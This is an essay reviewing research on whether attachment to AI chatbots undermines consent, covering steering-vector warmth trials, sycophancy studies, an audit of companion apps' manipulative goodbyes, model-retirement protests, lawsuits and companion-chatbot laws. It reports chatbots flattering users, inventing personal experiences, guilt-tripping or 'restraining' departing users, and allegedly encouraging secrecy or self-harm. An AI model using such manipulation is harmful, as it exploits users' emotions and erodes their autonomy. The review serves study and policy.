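Most philosophers think that deception about important facts makes consent invalid, but many other people disagree. In *Commonsense Consent*, Sommers (2020) asked people about cases in which someone agrees only because of a lie, such as agreeing to sex after a partner falsely claims not to have HIV, or signing a contract after the seller lies about the product. Participants tended to say that the deceived person had consented. Sommers suggests that this view may have influenced the law, which has been reluctant to treat sex obtained by deception as rape.

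People who think a deceived person consented may still disapprove of the lie. For example, someone could think that David Molko consented to join the Unification Church's training and still think the Church wronged him by hiding its name. Researchers have to ask about both consent and wrongdoing to find out whether people separate the two.

### Being able to decide well

In *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022) ran three studies on whether people think valid consent requires an autonomous decision or only the capacity to make one. In one story, a doctor offers Marvin ankle surgery and he agrees. Some participants read that Marvin first thinks carefully about the risks and his own values. Others read that he could do this but agrees without any thought, and a third group read that he is incapable of it. Participants then rated how far they agreed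 that his consent was valid, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Study | Decides carefully | Able to, but doesn't | Unable to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery, sex or a police search (364 people) | 5.98 | 6.38 | 4.78 |
| Surgery, with more detailed stories (384 people) | 6.15 | 5.93 | 5.21 |
| Selling a bracelet (153 people) | 5.84 | 4.80 | 2.75 |

In the surgery stories in the middle row, the careless Marvin acts on impulse, gives in to peer pressure, fails to inform himself or follows a superstition. Participants read that surgery was the wrong choice for him and that he would have refused it if he had thought properly. They still rated his consent about as highly as the careful Marvin's. Even when Marvin lacked the capacity to decide, the average rating was above the midpoint, so many people seem to accept consent that a doctor would have to reject.

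The bracelet story is about Jessica, who is recovering in hospital when Sam asks to sell a diamond bracelet that is precious to her. He cares only about the money and suspects that she will regret agreeing. When Jessica was capable of deciding but agreed without thinking, most participants condemned Sam for going ahead, yet on average they still considered her consent valid. After Sam sold the bracelet to an innocent buyer, 81% of participants considered the buyer its rightful owner if Jessica had decided carefully, 57% if she had been capable but careless, and 21% if medication had left her incapable.

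These answers suggest that people use consent to decide who has which rights, and judge separately whether someone behaved badly in getting it. They also support Enoch's view that a defect in consent can affect an innocent buyer. But careless consent scored lower here than careful consent. Some participants doubted that a patient recovering from surgery could think clearly, whatever the story said. Of the 303 people recruited, 143 failed the comprehension checks, so the results come from only about half of them.

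Overall, participants came closer to valuing sovereignty than non-alienation. They let a competent person decide even when she ignored her own values. They would probably consider Ana's consent valid, though they might still say that the company behaved badly. But these studies didn't test desires that someone else had spent months cultivating, and Demaree-Cotton and Sommers deliberately set aside interference by other people. A better test would describe Ana's final wish in the same words to all participants but tell only some of them that the company had cultivated it.

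Even if a clear majority agreed about whether Ana's consent is valid, they could be wrong, as English judges once were about rape in marriage. Popular opinion still matters in practice because juries decide cases like *R v Ali*. It also matters to philosophers who appeal to intuitions, as Enoch does about preferences caused by injustice. If many careful readers did not share his intuition, he would need a further argument.

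### A woman who stays with an abusive partner

The survey *Adaptive Preferences* similarly tested Stoljar's feminist intuition, that preferences shaped by oppressive norms cannot be autonomous, by asking people about a woman who endures domestic violence. Respondents often thought she had adapted her attitudes to her situation, but they tended to see those attitudes as rational, free and a reflection of who she was. Their views varied with their gender and politics, but not with the story's cultural setting.

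This suggests that many people don't share Stoljar's intuition, at least about this case. They may be imagining someone like Vasanti, who had nowhere better to go, rather than a woman who would choose the violence over a safe home. People can also believe that a woman stays freely without thinking that she permits her partner to hit her.

Some respondents also tended to blame the woman for the abuse. Khader worried about paternalism, but the survey suggests an opposite danger, that people who consider a woman free to leave may hold her responsible for what her partner does to her.

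## Trials of AI systems that cultivate attachment

Some researchers have come closer to Ana's case by randomly assigning people warmer or colder chatbots and following them for weeks. The most informative study so far, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), reports two trials with a total of 3,534 adults in the United Kingdom. In one, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people talked to one in a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

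### Turning warmth up and down

Kirk and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model, meaning that its developer has published the numbers that make it work, so others can alter them. A language model represents a conversation internally as long lists of numbers while it generates a reply. The researchers used thousands of pairs of replies, one friendly and one impersonal, to find another such list, called a steering vector. Adding the vector to the model's internal numbers makes its replies friendlier, and subtracting it makes them colder. The researchers could vary how much of it they added.

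The researchers steered the model rather than instructing it to be friendly, because a participant can undo an instruction by asking for a different style. When they simulated such requests, instructed models changed their style considerably, while steered models hardly changed.

The model was warm at the "relationship-seeking" end of the scale, where it joked, expressed emotions, confided in people and talked as if it had personal experiences. It was formal and distant at the relationship-avoiding end. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss either emotional matters or British policy, with a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. Memory made little difference to most results.

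### Wanting more and liking less

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking an experience (taking pleasure in it) from wanting it (being driven to seek it). The two usually go together, but a gambler may want to play long after he has stopped enjoying it. Parfit's imaginary drug, which gives no pleasure but leaves a strong desire for the next injection, is an extreme case of wanting without liking.

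To measure liking, Kirk and colleagues asked participants after each conversation to rate how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, on scales from 0 to 100. In the first session, participants rated relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings fell for the relationship-seeking models and rose for the relationship-avoiding ones. Participants found the two kinds equally helpful throughout.

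The signs of attachment did not fade in the same way. The table gives the average difference between people who used relationship-seeking models and those who used relationship-avoiding ones in the four-week trial.

| What participants reported, from 0 to 100 | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.04 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.34 |
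| Relying on the AI or wanting to consult it between sessions | +2.71 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend and not a tool | +14.48 |
| Belief that AI systems are actually conscious | +4.93 |

Kirk and colleagues call this sadness separation distress and treat it as their main measure of wanting. This distress rose over the month in every group, and faster with relationship-seeking models. In the single-session trial, a friendlier chatbot had no detectable effect on people's intention to seek AI companionship a month later. This suggests that the desire takes repeated contact to develop. But the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so comparing the trials gives weaker evidence than comparing groups within either one.

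Kirk and colleagues found that people also felt less connected and understood as the weeks passed, and that this decline was faster with relationship-seeking models. They considered whether the pattern might be innocent, since excitement also fades in a good marriage while attachment deepens. But in a deepening friendship, one would expect people to feel more connected and understood over time.

The rise in sadness is harder to interpret. Participants rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", and most of the rise came in the fourth and last week. In the first three weeks the conversations would resume on Monday, but in the fourth they were over for good, so part of the rise may reflect the permanent loss of the chatbot rather than a stronger desire for it. This can't explain the difference between the warm and cold groups, since both lost their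 chatbots.

### One more person in every 23

Because averages can hide strong individual reactions, Kirk and colleagues checked whether each participant's liking and wanting of the chatbot rose or fell over the month. Both rose in 45.2% of people and both fell in 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the chatbot more without wanting it more. The remaining 23.0% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers describe as a sign that dependency was forming.

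Using a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one led to about one extra case of this dependency profile for every 23 people. Discussing emotional matters instead of policy had an effect of the same size. Among people who had both a relationship-seeking model and emotional conversations, there was one extra case for every 11 people, compared with those who had neither.

The profile depends on the direction of the two trends, so someone whose enjoyment fell slightly while her sadness rose slightly would fit it, and fitting it is not a diagnosis. Relationship-seeking models also started out more appealing, so their appeal had further to fall. Some of the extra cases may therefore come from novelty wearing off rather than from growing desire.

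Kirk and colleagues found that four weeks with a relationship-seeking model had no discernible benefit for depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection or general well-being. Such a benefit might have made it reasonable for people to want more of the attachment. The average effect on emotional health was almost exactly zero, and the estimate was precise enough to make even a modest benefit unlikely. People felt slightly better straight after talking to the friendlier models, but this effect weakened over the month. Those who discussed emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy. The participants were ordinary adults, and the results could be better or worse for very lonely people.

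### How much warmth is most effective

Steering the model moderately toward friendliness produced the most liking, the most attachment and the strongest intention to seek AI companionship. People reacted less well to the strongest steering. In *CompanionSim* (2026), US participants rated chatbots that showed companionship behaviours as slightly less likeable and less trustworthy than chatbots that did not. Women accounted for most of this effect. So acting like a friend is not enough to make people fond of a system, but a company that tests different levels of warmth may find one that works.

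Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they were becoming more relationship-seeking. The researchers' own model produced the most attachment at half the full steering strength. The typical 2025 model was about as warm as theirs at a little over a quarter of full strength, so many companies may already be close to the level that produces the most attachment.

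The researchers also tested attachment by letting participants choose, at the end of the study, whether to leave at once or spend extra, unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot. 44% said goodbye. Participants were about twice as likely to do so after a month as after a single session, though this again compares two trials. Moderately relationship-seeking models produced the most goodbyes, but many people also said goodbye to the coldest model, so the average difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models was not statistically significant.

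The steering vector for relationship-seeking changed both the model's friendliness, which a company can offer honestly, and its talk of experiences it never had, so the trial cannot show which of the two made people attached. If it was the friendliness, they are like the Ana whom the company openly befriended, but if it was the invented experiences, they are closer to the Ana whom it deceived.

The change in beliefs about consciousness is troubling for a similar reason. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could be conscious, but the participants became more inclined to think so because the researchers had adjusted the system's behavior, not because of new evidence or arguments. Someone who comes to believe in this way that a chatbot can feel hurt may find it harder to refuse its requests, and her consent will then rest partly on a belief for which she has no good evidence.

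### A month with ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or any topic they liked. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could explain both changes.

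The results only partly agree with those of Kirk and colleagues. People who used the expressive voice were less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who used text, after the researchers adjusted for how long each person talked. But the expressive voice also led people to talk for longer, so the adjustment may hide part of its effect. People who talked for longer were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. This is a correlation, since the researchers set only a daily minimum for how long people talked, and lonely people may use chatbots more.

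Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, used the same trial to study something closer to a cultivated desire. Before and after the month, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI, a human or both about personal issues. The share choosing an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The share choosing an AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among people assigned to personal topics, but barely changed among those assigned to non-personal topics. Because topics were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that personal conversations caused the shift.

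Yet Fang and colleagues had found slightly less emotional dependence among people assigned to personal topics than among those free to discuss anything. The two findings are compatible, because someone can prefer to take her problems to a chatbot without being upset when she can't use it. A stronger preference for AI therefore doesn't necessarily indicate greater emotional dependence.

Learning may also explain some of the shift. In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would prefer to talk to an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute conversation about an emotional experience. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. The AI had also given more emotional support than people expected. If people already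 wanted support and learned that an AI was better at giving it than they had thought, they resemble Elster's farm labourer who learns what city life offers. Learning fits Kirk and colleagues' four-week results less well, because their participants felt less understood over time.

### Flattery

A chatbot can also win people over by agreeing with them. Indranil Sen's *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* describes a study, published in *Science* in March 2026, in which 11 AI models endorsed users' positions 49% more often than humans did. In the study's experiments with 2,405 participants, flattering answers could make people more certain that they were right and less willing to take responsibility or settle a disagreement.

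*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a preprint that appears to report the same research, also reports that people trusted the flattering model more and said they were more likely to use it again. That model's answers were less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or how that person might see it.

If a friend warned Ana not to share her bank account, a chatbot that took Ana's side might leave her surer of her decision and less inclined to listen, even if it never told her to avoid the friend. It would then be making her less ready to answer criticism, a readiness that Westlund's account treats as part of autonomy. However, the experiments measured how people dealt with conflicts and did not test whether they gave the chatbot anything.

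Flattery may also help explain the attachment that Kirk and colleagues found. In tests before their trials, the share of flattering answers rose from 36.9% with strong relationship-avoiding steering to 88.6% with strong relationship-seeking steering. Those tests used a wider range of steering than the trials, but some participants may still have grown fond of being agreed with.

### What remains months later

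Attachment would be less worrying if its effects disappeared soon after people stopped using the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues measured the intention to seek AI companionship at the end of the four weeks, so we cannot tell from this measurement how long that intention lasts.

The best evidence about lasting change comes from ordinary persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers. They contacted 2,782 people again five to ten months later. In this group, a conversation with an AI had originally moved opinions on British policy by 12.9 points out of 100, and 1.9 points of that change remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

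*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) makes a stronger claim that the effects last, but its follow-up covered only 47 people, about two weeks later. The larger study suggests that most of the effect of a single conversation wears off. Companion chatbots can talk to the same person many times, though, and Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether repetition sustains or strengthens the effect.

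The researchers also tested whether an AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. After talking to an AI, they gave about 21 pence more on average than people who had chatted about something neutral. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

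Participants actually agreed to a real request, but attachment is an unlikely explanation. The typical conversation lasted ten minutes, and the researchers had instructed the AI to explain what donations achieve. In the experiments on policy, the AI's advantage came mainly from making more factual claims, and it vanished when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person. Giving people true reasons is normally a respectable way to get their agreement. But participants in the policy experiments suspected accurate persuaders of lying almost as often as inaccurate ones.

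### From wanting to agreeing

The evidence so far does not show that people who come to want a chatbot's company more will also agree to more of what it asks. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, studied 14,779 people and found that talking to an AI raised the share who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. But they found no evidence that its effects on attitudes were correlated with its effects on behaviour. A chatbot might likewise deepen someone's affection without making her more willing to share her bank account, or get her to share it when she feels no affection for the chatbot.

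*Tailored to you* (2026) cites earlier research by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported acting on an AI's advice about health, careers and relationships after talking to it for only 20 minutes. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, comfort in sharing personal thoughts averaged 68 out of 100 across all groups, and relationship-seeking added little to it. A company that only wanted Ana's secrets might therefore not need to befriend her for six months.

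*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, reports the experiment most like Ana's case. For a week, 22 people exchanged messages with two partners they believed were human, one of which was an AI. They came to trust the AI more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human. Here trust did come before the request, but the sample was very small and the researchers deceived participants about whom they were talking to. The study also didn't test an AI that made the request without first building trust, so the AI may have succeeded for some other reason.

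None of these trials tested whether people who become attached to a chatbot will grant it something important that they would have refused at the start. Kirk and colleagues may soon provide part of the answer. Each week, their participants discussed donating some of a £5 bonus to charity and whether to continue with the study, and the researchers plan to report those results separately. If people with relationship-seeking models gave more, that would link attachment to agreement, though giving away part of a small bonus is very different from giving a chatbot access to one's bank account.

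In a more direct experiment, researchers would ask people on the first day for real access to something, such as their calendar or messages, then randomly assign them a warmer or colder chatbot for several months and ask again. Half of the second requests could come from an unfamiliar chatbot, to test whether people had become attached to one system or just more comfortable with AI. Before the second request, some participants could be told that their chatbot was designed to win them over, to see whether they would still grant access. The researchers could also repeat the request after a month without the chatbot.

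To run such an experiment ethically, researchers would probably have to get participants' permission before trying to influence what they want. The experiment would still differ from Ana's case in this respect, because her company never asked for her permission.

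## Companion chatbots in use: attachment, requests and regulation

Companies began offering chatbots as friends and partners before anyone had run such an experiment. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai now have hundreds of millions of users, according to *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025). A user might reach an agreement like Ana's in steps. The chatbot responds warmly, she confides in it and comes to rely on it, and it then asks her to stay longer, pay, share data or grant access to something. Researchers have observed some of these steps in real products, but others appear only in lawsuits or are inferred from how the companies make money.

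### Attachment in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Both lead authors work at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, they had language models read the conversations. One model filtered out those of little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. In a test, over 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, though ratings one level apart can still differ a lot on a four-level scale.

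The researchers looked for disempowerment, which they define as having false beliefs about reality, making value judgements untrue to one's own values, or acting against those values. They could seldom tell someone's values from a conversation, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a user who asks what to say to his girlfriend at every turn, and sends each suggestion word for word, has handed over decisions that depend on his values, whether or not he comes to regret it.

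Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). The researchers also rated conditions that might make people easier to influence. The Decoder reports that emotional attachment appeared in one conversation in 1,200, and reliance and dependency in one in 2,500. Some of the most attached users treated Claude as a spouse, with a name and an anniversary, and kept files to preserve its personality between conversations. Some of the most dependent users asked whether to shower or eat first. About a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence involved people whose other sources of support had collapsed.

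Stronger attachment correlated with more signs that users had adopted false beliefs or acted against their values. Attachment may not be the cause, since a person in crisis may be more likely both to grow attached to a chatbot and to do things she regrets.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Approval was also above average when users had apparently come to believe something false, but well below average when they had acted against their values. The low ratings are unsurprising because the researchers identified those cases partly by users' expressions of regret. The high ratings are more worrying because people who don't notice that a conversation has misled them have no reason to complain. Training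 on users' approval could therefore reward misleading replies, as it did for Williams and colleagues. Sharma and colleagues tested one such training signal of Anthropic's on invented conversations and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering replies.

This is good evidence that some people become attached to a general-purpose assistant and depend on it, but weaker evidence about consent. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they could not see anyone's wishes change over months, and they did not measure whether Claude asked users for anything. In most of the worrying conversations, users themselves asked for the reassurance or instructions. Rates may also be quite different on apps designed for companionship.

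Attachment can also do people good. In an earlier study, De Freitas and other colleagues asked 314 people to talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week. They report that such conversations can relieve loneliness because users feel heard. Kirk and colleagues found no such benefit after four weeks with a warm chatbot, so the relief may be brief or may depend on how lonely someone is to begin with. Users' accounts are often more enthusiastic. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes one user who wrote that a chatbot's warmth and understanding had changed their daily life. Such users may be right, but Harman's doubts about gladness that comes from attachment apply here too.

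### Six ways to answer a goodbye

The best evidence about what companion apps ask of people concerns requests to stay a little longer. De Freitas and colleagues found that users said goodbye before logging off in 12% to 23% of conversations in three datasets, and in more than half of some of the longest ones. After a farewell, the app can detect that the user is about to leave and try to change her mind.

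The researchers tested six popular companion apps by having GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with each app's chatbot and then say goodbye. They collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app, and two people checked each reply for emotional manipulation. They found it in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five apps. They found none in the replies from the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being and belongs to a public benefit corporation.

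The manipulative replies fell into six types. In a later experiment, the researchers gave real people examples of five of these types and recorded what they did next.

| Type of reply | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 |
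| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 |
| Fear of missing out | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3.2% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Neutral goodbye, for comparison | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 0.23 | 16 |

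The shares add up to more than 100%, so some replies must have fitted more than one type.

The simulated user had sent only a few messages, so the audit shows how these apps treat new users but not how they treat someone who has been talking to them for six months. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and some of the possessive replies may have come from characters who are supposed to be possessive. That explanation is less plausible for Replika, which offers each user a single supportive companion. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics come from developers' instructions or emerge from training, and whether designers know how common they are.

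### Staying without enjoying it

The paper counts the audit as one of its four experiments. The other three had human participants. In the first of those three, 1,161 adults talked for 15 minutes to a chatbot called Jessie, which the researchers had built to resemble a companion app. Each then chose a goodbye message, received one of the replies in the table, and could leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

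All five manipulative replies made people stay longer and write more. The paper reports the largest increase in messages, up to 14-fold, when the chatbot promised one more thing to say. This multiple is large partly because people who received a neutral goodbye sent almost no messages. The most effective reply kept people less than a minute and a half longer.

The promise of one more thing made people curious, and the other tactics worked partly by making people angry. Angry people wrote more, but their anger did not make them stay longer. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in 75.4% of them the participant said again that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, even when the chatbot had pretended to grab them by the arm. Others were not polite, and one replied, "Are you threatening me?" Much of the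 extra engagement therefore came from people trying to end the conversation and should not be counted as agreement to stay.

In the next experiment, 1,160 people talked to the chatbot for either five or fifteen minutes before receiving a neutral goodbye or the promise of one more thing. The promise worked as well after five minutes as after fifteen, so this kind of curiosity evidently needs little or no attachment. Guilt might matter more to someone who has been talking to the same companion for months, but the researchers did not test this.

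The last experiment measured how these tactics could harm the company. The researchers showed 1,137 people an imaginary exchange with a companion app and asked them to rate their reactions from 0 to 100. The average intention to stop using the app was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 74 after the attempt at restraint and 70 after the plea not to leave. The attempt at restraint and the plea also made people readier to warn others about the app and to say someone should sue the company. Participants saw the promise of one more thing as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it did not significantly increase any of these reactions. The tactic that kept people longest was therefore among the least likely to drive them away, so a company cannot rely on complaints to detect it.

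These tactics do not fit the hard version of Ana's case, because most of these people still wanted to leave, whereas Ana had come to want what the system asked for. The experiments are better evidence that a chatbot can get people to stay through their curiosity and politeness than that it can do so by cultivating a desire.

### Requests for money, data and access

At the time of the audit, every app except Flourish sold paid extras, and three of them also showed ads. A company that makes money this way has a reason to keep users talking, and may have a reason to let an attached user pay for a closer relationship. But De Freitas and colleagues did not test requests for money.

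The evidence about personal data comes from allegations. Kentucky, which sued Character.AI in January 2026, claims that the company's technology "induces users into divulging their most private thoughts and emotions". According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character.AI*, the state also alleges that the company later used people's data to train its language model, which was not its original purpose for the data. KSAT's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports a related claim by Arizona against OpenAI, that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents or friends.

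| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth that creates attachment | Observed | Randomised trials with warmer and colder chatbots |
| Disclosure | Observed, but systems' encouragement of it is alleged | Conversations with Claude; claims by Kentucky and Arizona |
| Reliance | Observed, though severe cases are rare | Conversations with Claude |
| Request to stay | Observed | Audit of companion apps |
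| Request to pay | Inferred | The apps' business models |
| Use of data obtained through attachment | Alleged | Kentucky's complaint |
| Request for access to accounts | Inferred | Ana's hypothetical case |

Even the observed steps come from studies of different people using different systems. No one in these studies went through every step, so the studies do not show that warmth leads to disclosure, disclosure to reliance, and reliance to agreement.

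### Users who wanted their companions back

People sometimes discover how attached they are to a chatbot when a company changes or withdraws it. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play from its app. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) reports that roughly half of Replika's users were in romantic relationships with their companions. Users kept their accounts and their companions' names, but some concluded that the companion was no longer the same being. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) cites research in which users described the change as equivalent to their companion's death.

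Something similar happened with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had not sold as a companion. In August 2025, four months after withdrawing an update that had made the model flattering, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 as the default in ChatGPT. Users protested under the slogan #keep4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users, and that a second wave of protest followed in early 2026 when OpenAI announced that it would end developers' access too. The restoration gave attached users a reason to pay, though it does not show how many subscribed because of it.

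There is a good case for honouring such demands, because both companies had offered people something they came to value and then removed it abruptly. A company that helped create an attachment has more responsibility for the people who are attached. Galbraith's doctor could not refuse a pedestrian a hospital bed on the ground that he had created her need for one. Users were also asking for more than the return of a friend. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* found relational attachment in 402 of 1,482 posts, and many people objected to losing a choice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examined a much larger collection of posts and found that about 10% concerned users' rights and the governance of AI. Other posts discussed notice periods, the pace of the retirement and whether OpenAI should keep old versions available.

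One argument for discounting users' demands to keep a system is that attachment would make them want to keep it whether or not it was good for them. A researcher quoted in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* warned that a model tuned to users' emotions may lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make it hard to withdraw even if it proved harmful. The paper suggests that research on attachment supports reading the protest as grief rather than a rational judgement that the new model was worse. The loudest posts are also a poor guide to what most users want.

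These interpretations can both be true, because a grieving user can also be right that the new model reasons badly. *The GPT-4o Shock* includes complaints of both kinds. Dismissing every complaint as a symptom of attachment would be as unfair as it was to dismiss disabled people's satisfaction with their lives as adaptation.

The weight a demand deserves also depends on what the company would use it to justify. A wish to keep a companion is a poor reason to keep a dangerous model running, but a strong reason to give people notice, let them save their conversations and allow time for a farewell. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), which analysed discussions among companion users, found that those who ended the relationship themselves showed a greater sense of closure.

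### What the lawsuits allege

In 2024, Megan Garcia filed the best-known lawsuit over a companion chatbot. She sued Character.AI and Google after her son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself at 14, alleging that a Character.AI chatbot had encouraged him. Both companies settled in January 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Character.AI chatbots urged users to self-harm, Kentucky lawsuit alleges*. The settlement does not establish what caused the boy's death or whether he had become dependent on the chatbot.

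Kentucky filed its case in the same month. The state accuses Character.AI of preying on children's inability to tell real friends from artificial ones, and of encouraging isolation and psychological manipulation. Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky AG's lawsuit says AI company 'preys' on youth* (2026) reports the company's reply that user safety is its highest priority and that it has stopped under-18s in the United States from having open-ended chats. An unredacted version of the complaint later quoted a chatbot advising a user to starve for a week or two. It is unclear how the conversations the state cites were produced, which matters because testers can provoke replies that ordinary users would rarely see.

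On 14 October 2026, eight states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. They accuse it of designing ChatGPT to encourage emotional dependence and of misleading users about the risks, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it. That average could still include a few heavy users. The states have not proven their allegations in court, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026).

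The states rely mainly on consumer protection law, which prohibits companies from treating customers unfairly or deceptively. If the states win, a court could penalise the company and make it change its product without deciding whether any user's agreement was valid. Most of the allegations also concern children, whose capacity to consent is limited. A victory would therefore settle little about the consent of a competent adult like Ana.

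### Rules for companion chatbots

The first American laws on companion chatbots mostly require companies to tell users what they are talking to. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to tell users that the companion is not human at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours. Companies must also refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards For AI Companions Are Now In Effect* reports penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which only the state's attorney general can seek.

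California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, and it too requires disclosure and procedures for preventing self-harm, according to Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026).

Newer laws regulate the design of the relationship between chatbot and user, but mainly for children. In September 2026, California passed Adam's Law. By default, a companion chatbot may not keep a lasting memory of its conversations with a child, send the child push notifications, or allow more than one hour of continuous use or two hours of use a day. Only a parent or guardian can change these settings, although National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* notes some exceptions on memory for users aged 16 and over. Companies must either check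 users' ages or give everyone the same protections.

New York went further in October 2026 with a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. A chatbot talking to someone under 18 may not claim to have human emotions or a personal relationship with the user, make emotional appeals, or flatter. The Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) adds that the chatbot may not use what the child said about personal matters in an earlier session, or encourage the child to keep the conversations secret, which is a known grooming tactic. Several farewells in the audit would break these rules if the user were a child.

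Warmth can be hard to distinguish from manipulation because the two often use the same words. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press, in *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026), that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, so it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends. A chatbot that tells a nervous child she has prepared well for a test might be encouraging or flattering her.

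China's rules cover adults too. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued them in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that simulate a person's character and sustain an emotional interaction with the user. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists emotional dependency and the exploitation of vulnerable users among the risks that concerned the authorities. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*, Article 19 requires companies to give users a convenient way to leave. A chatbot that ignored a goodbye would probably go against the aim of that rule, but the service might still comply if the screen had a working exit button.

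Such rules can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) describes Chinese users who protested as they lost their companions during the transition to the new rules. A regulator that ends an unhealthy attachment overnight causes the same grief as a company that does so for commercial reasons, and has the same reasons to give notice.

The California and New York laws, as lawyers summarize them, do not prevent a company from relying on permission an adult gave because she had become attached to its chatbot. China's rules may come closer because they address exploitation, but a right to leave does not determine what a company may do with permission it already has. De Freitas and colleagues argue that manipulative farewells fall under the European Union's AI Act, which restricts some manipulative techniques. But restricting a technique does not cancel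 the agreements a company obtained by using it, and an adult who wanted to cancel one would still have to rely on older law, such as undue influence.

If Ana lived in New York, the company would have to remind her at least every three hours that she was not talking to a human, which she has known from the first day. She would not learn from the reminder that the company profits from her attachment, or that it had planned to ask for access to her bank account.
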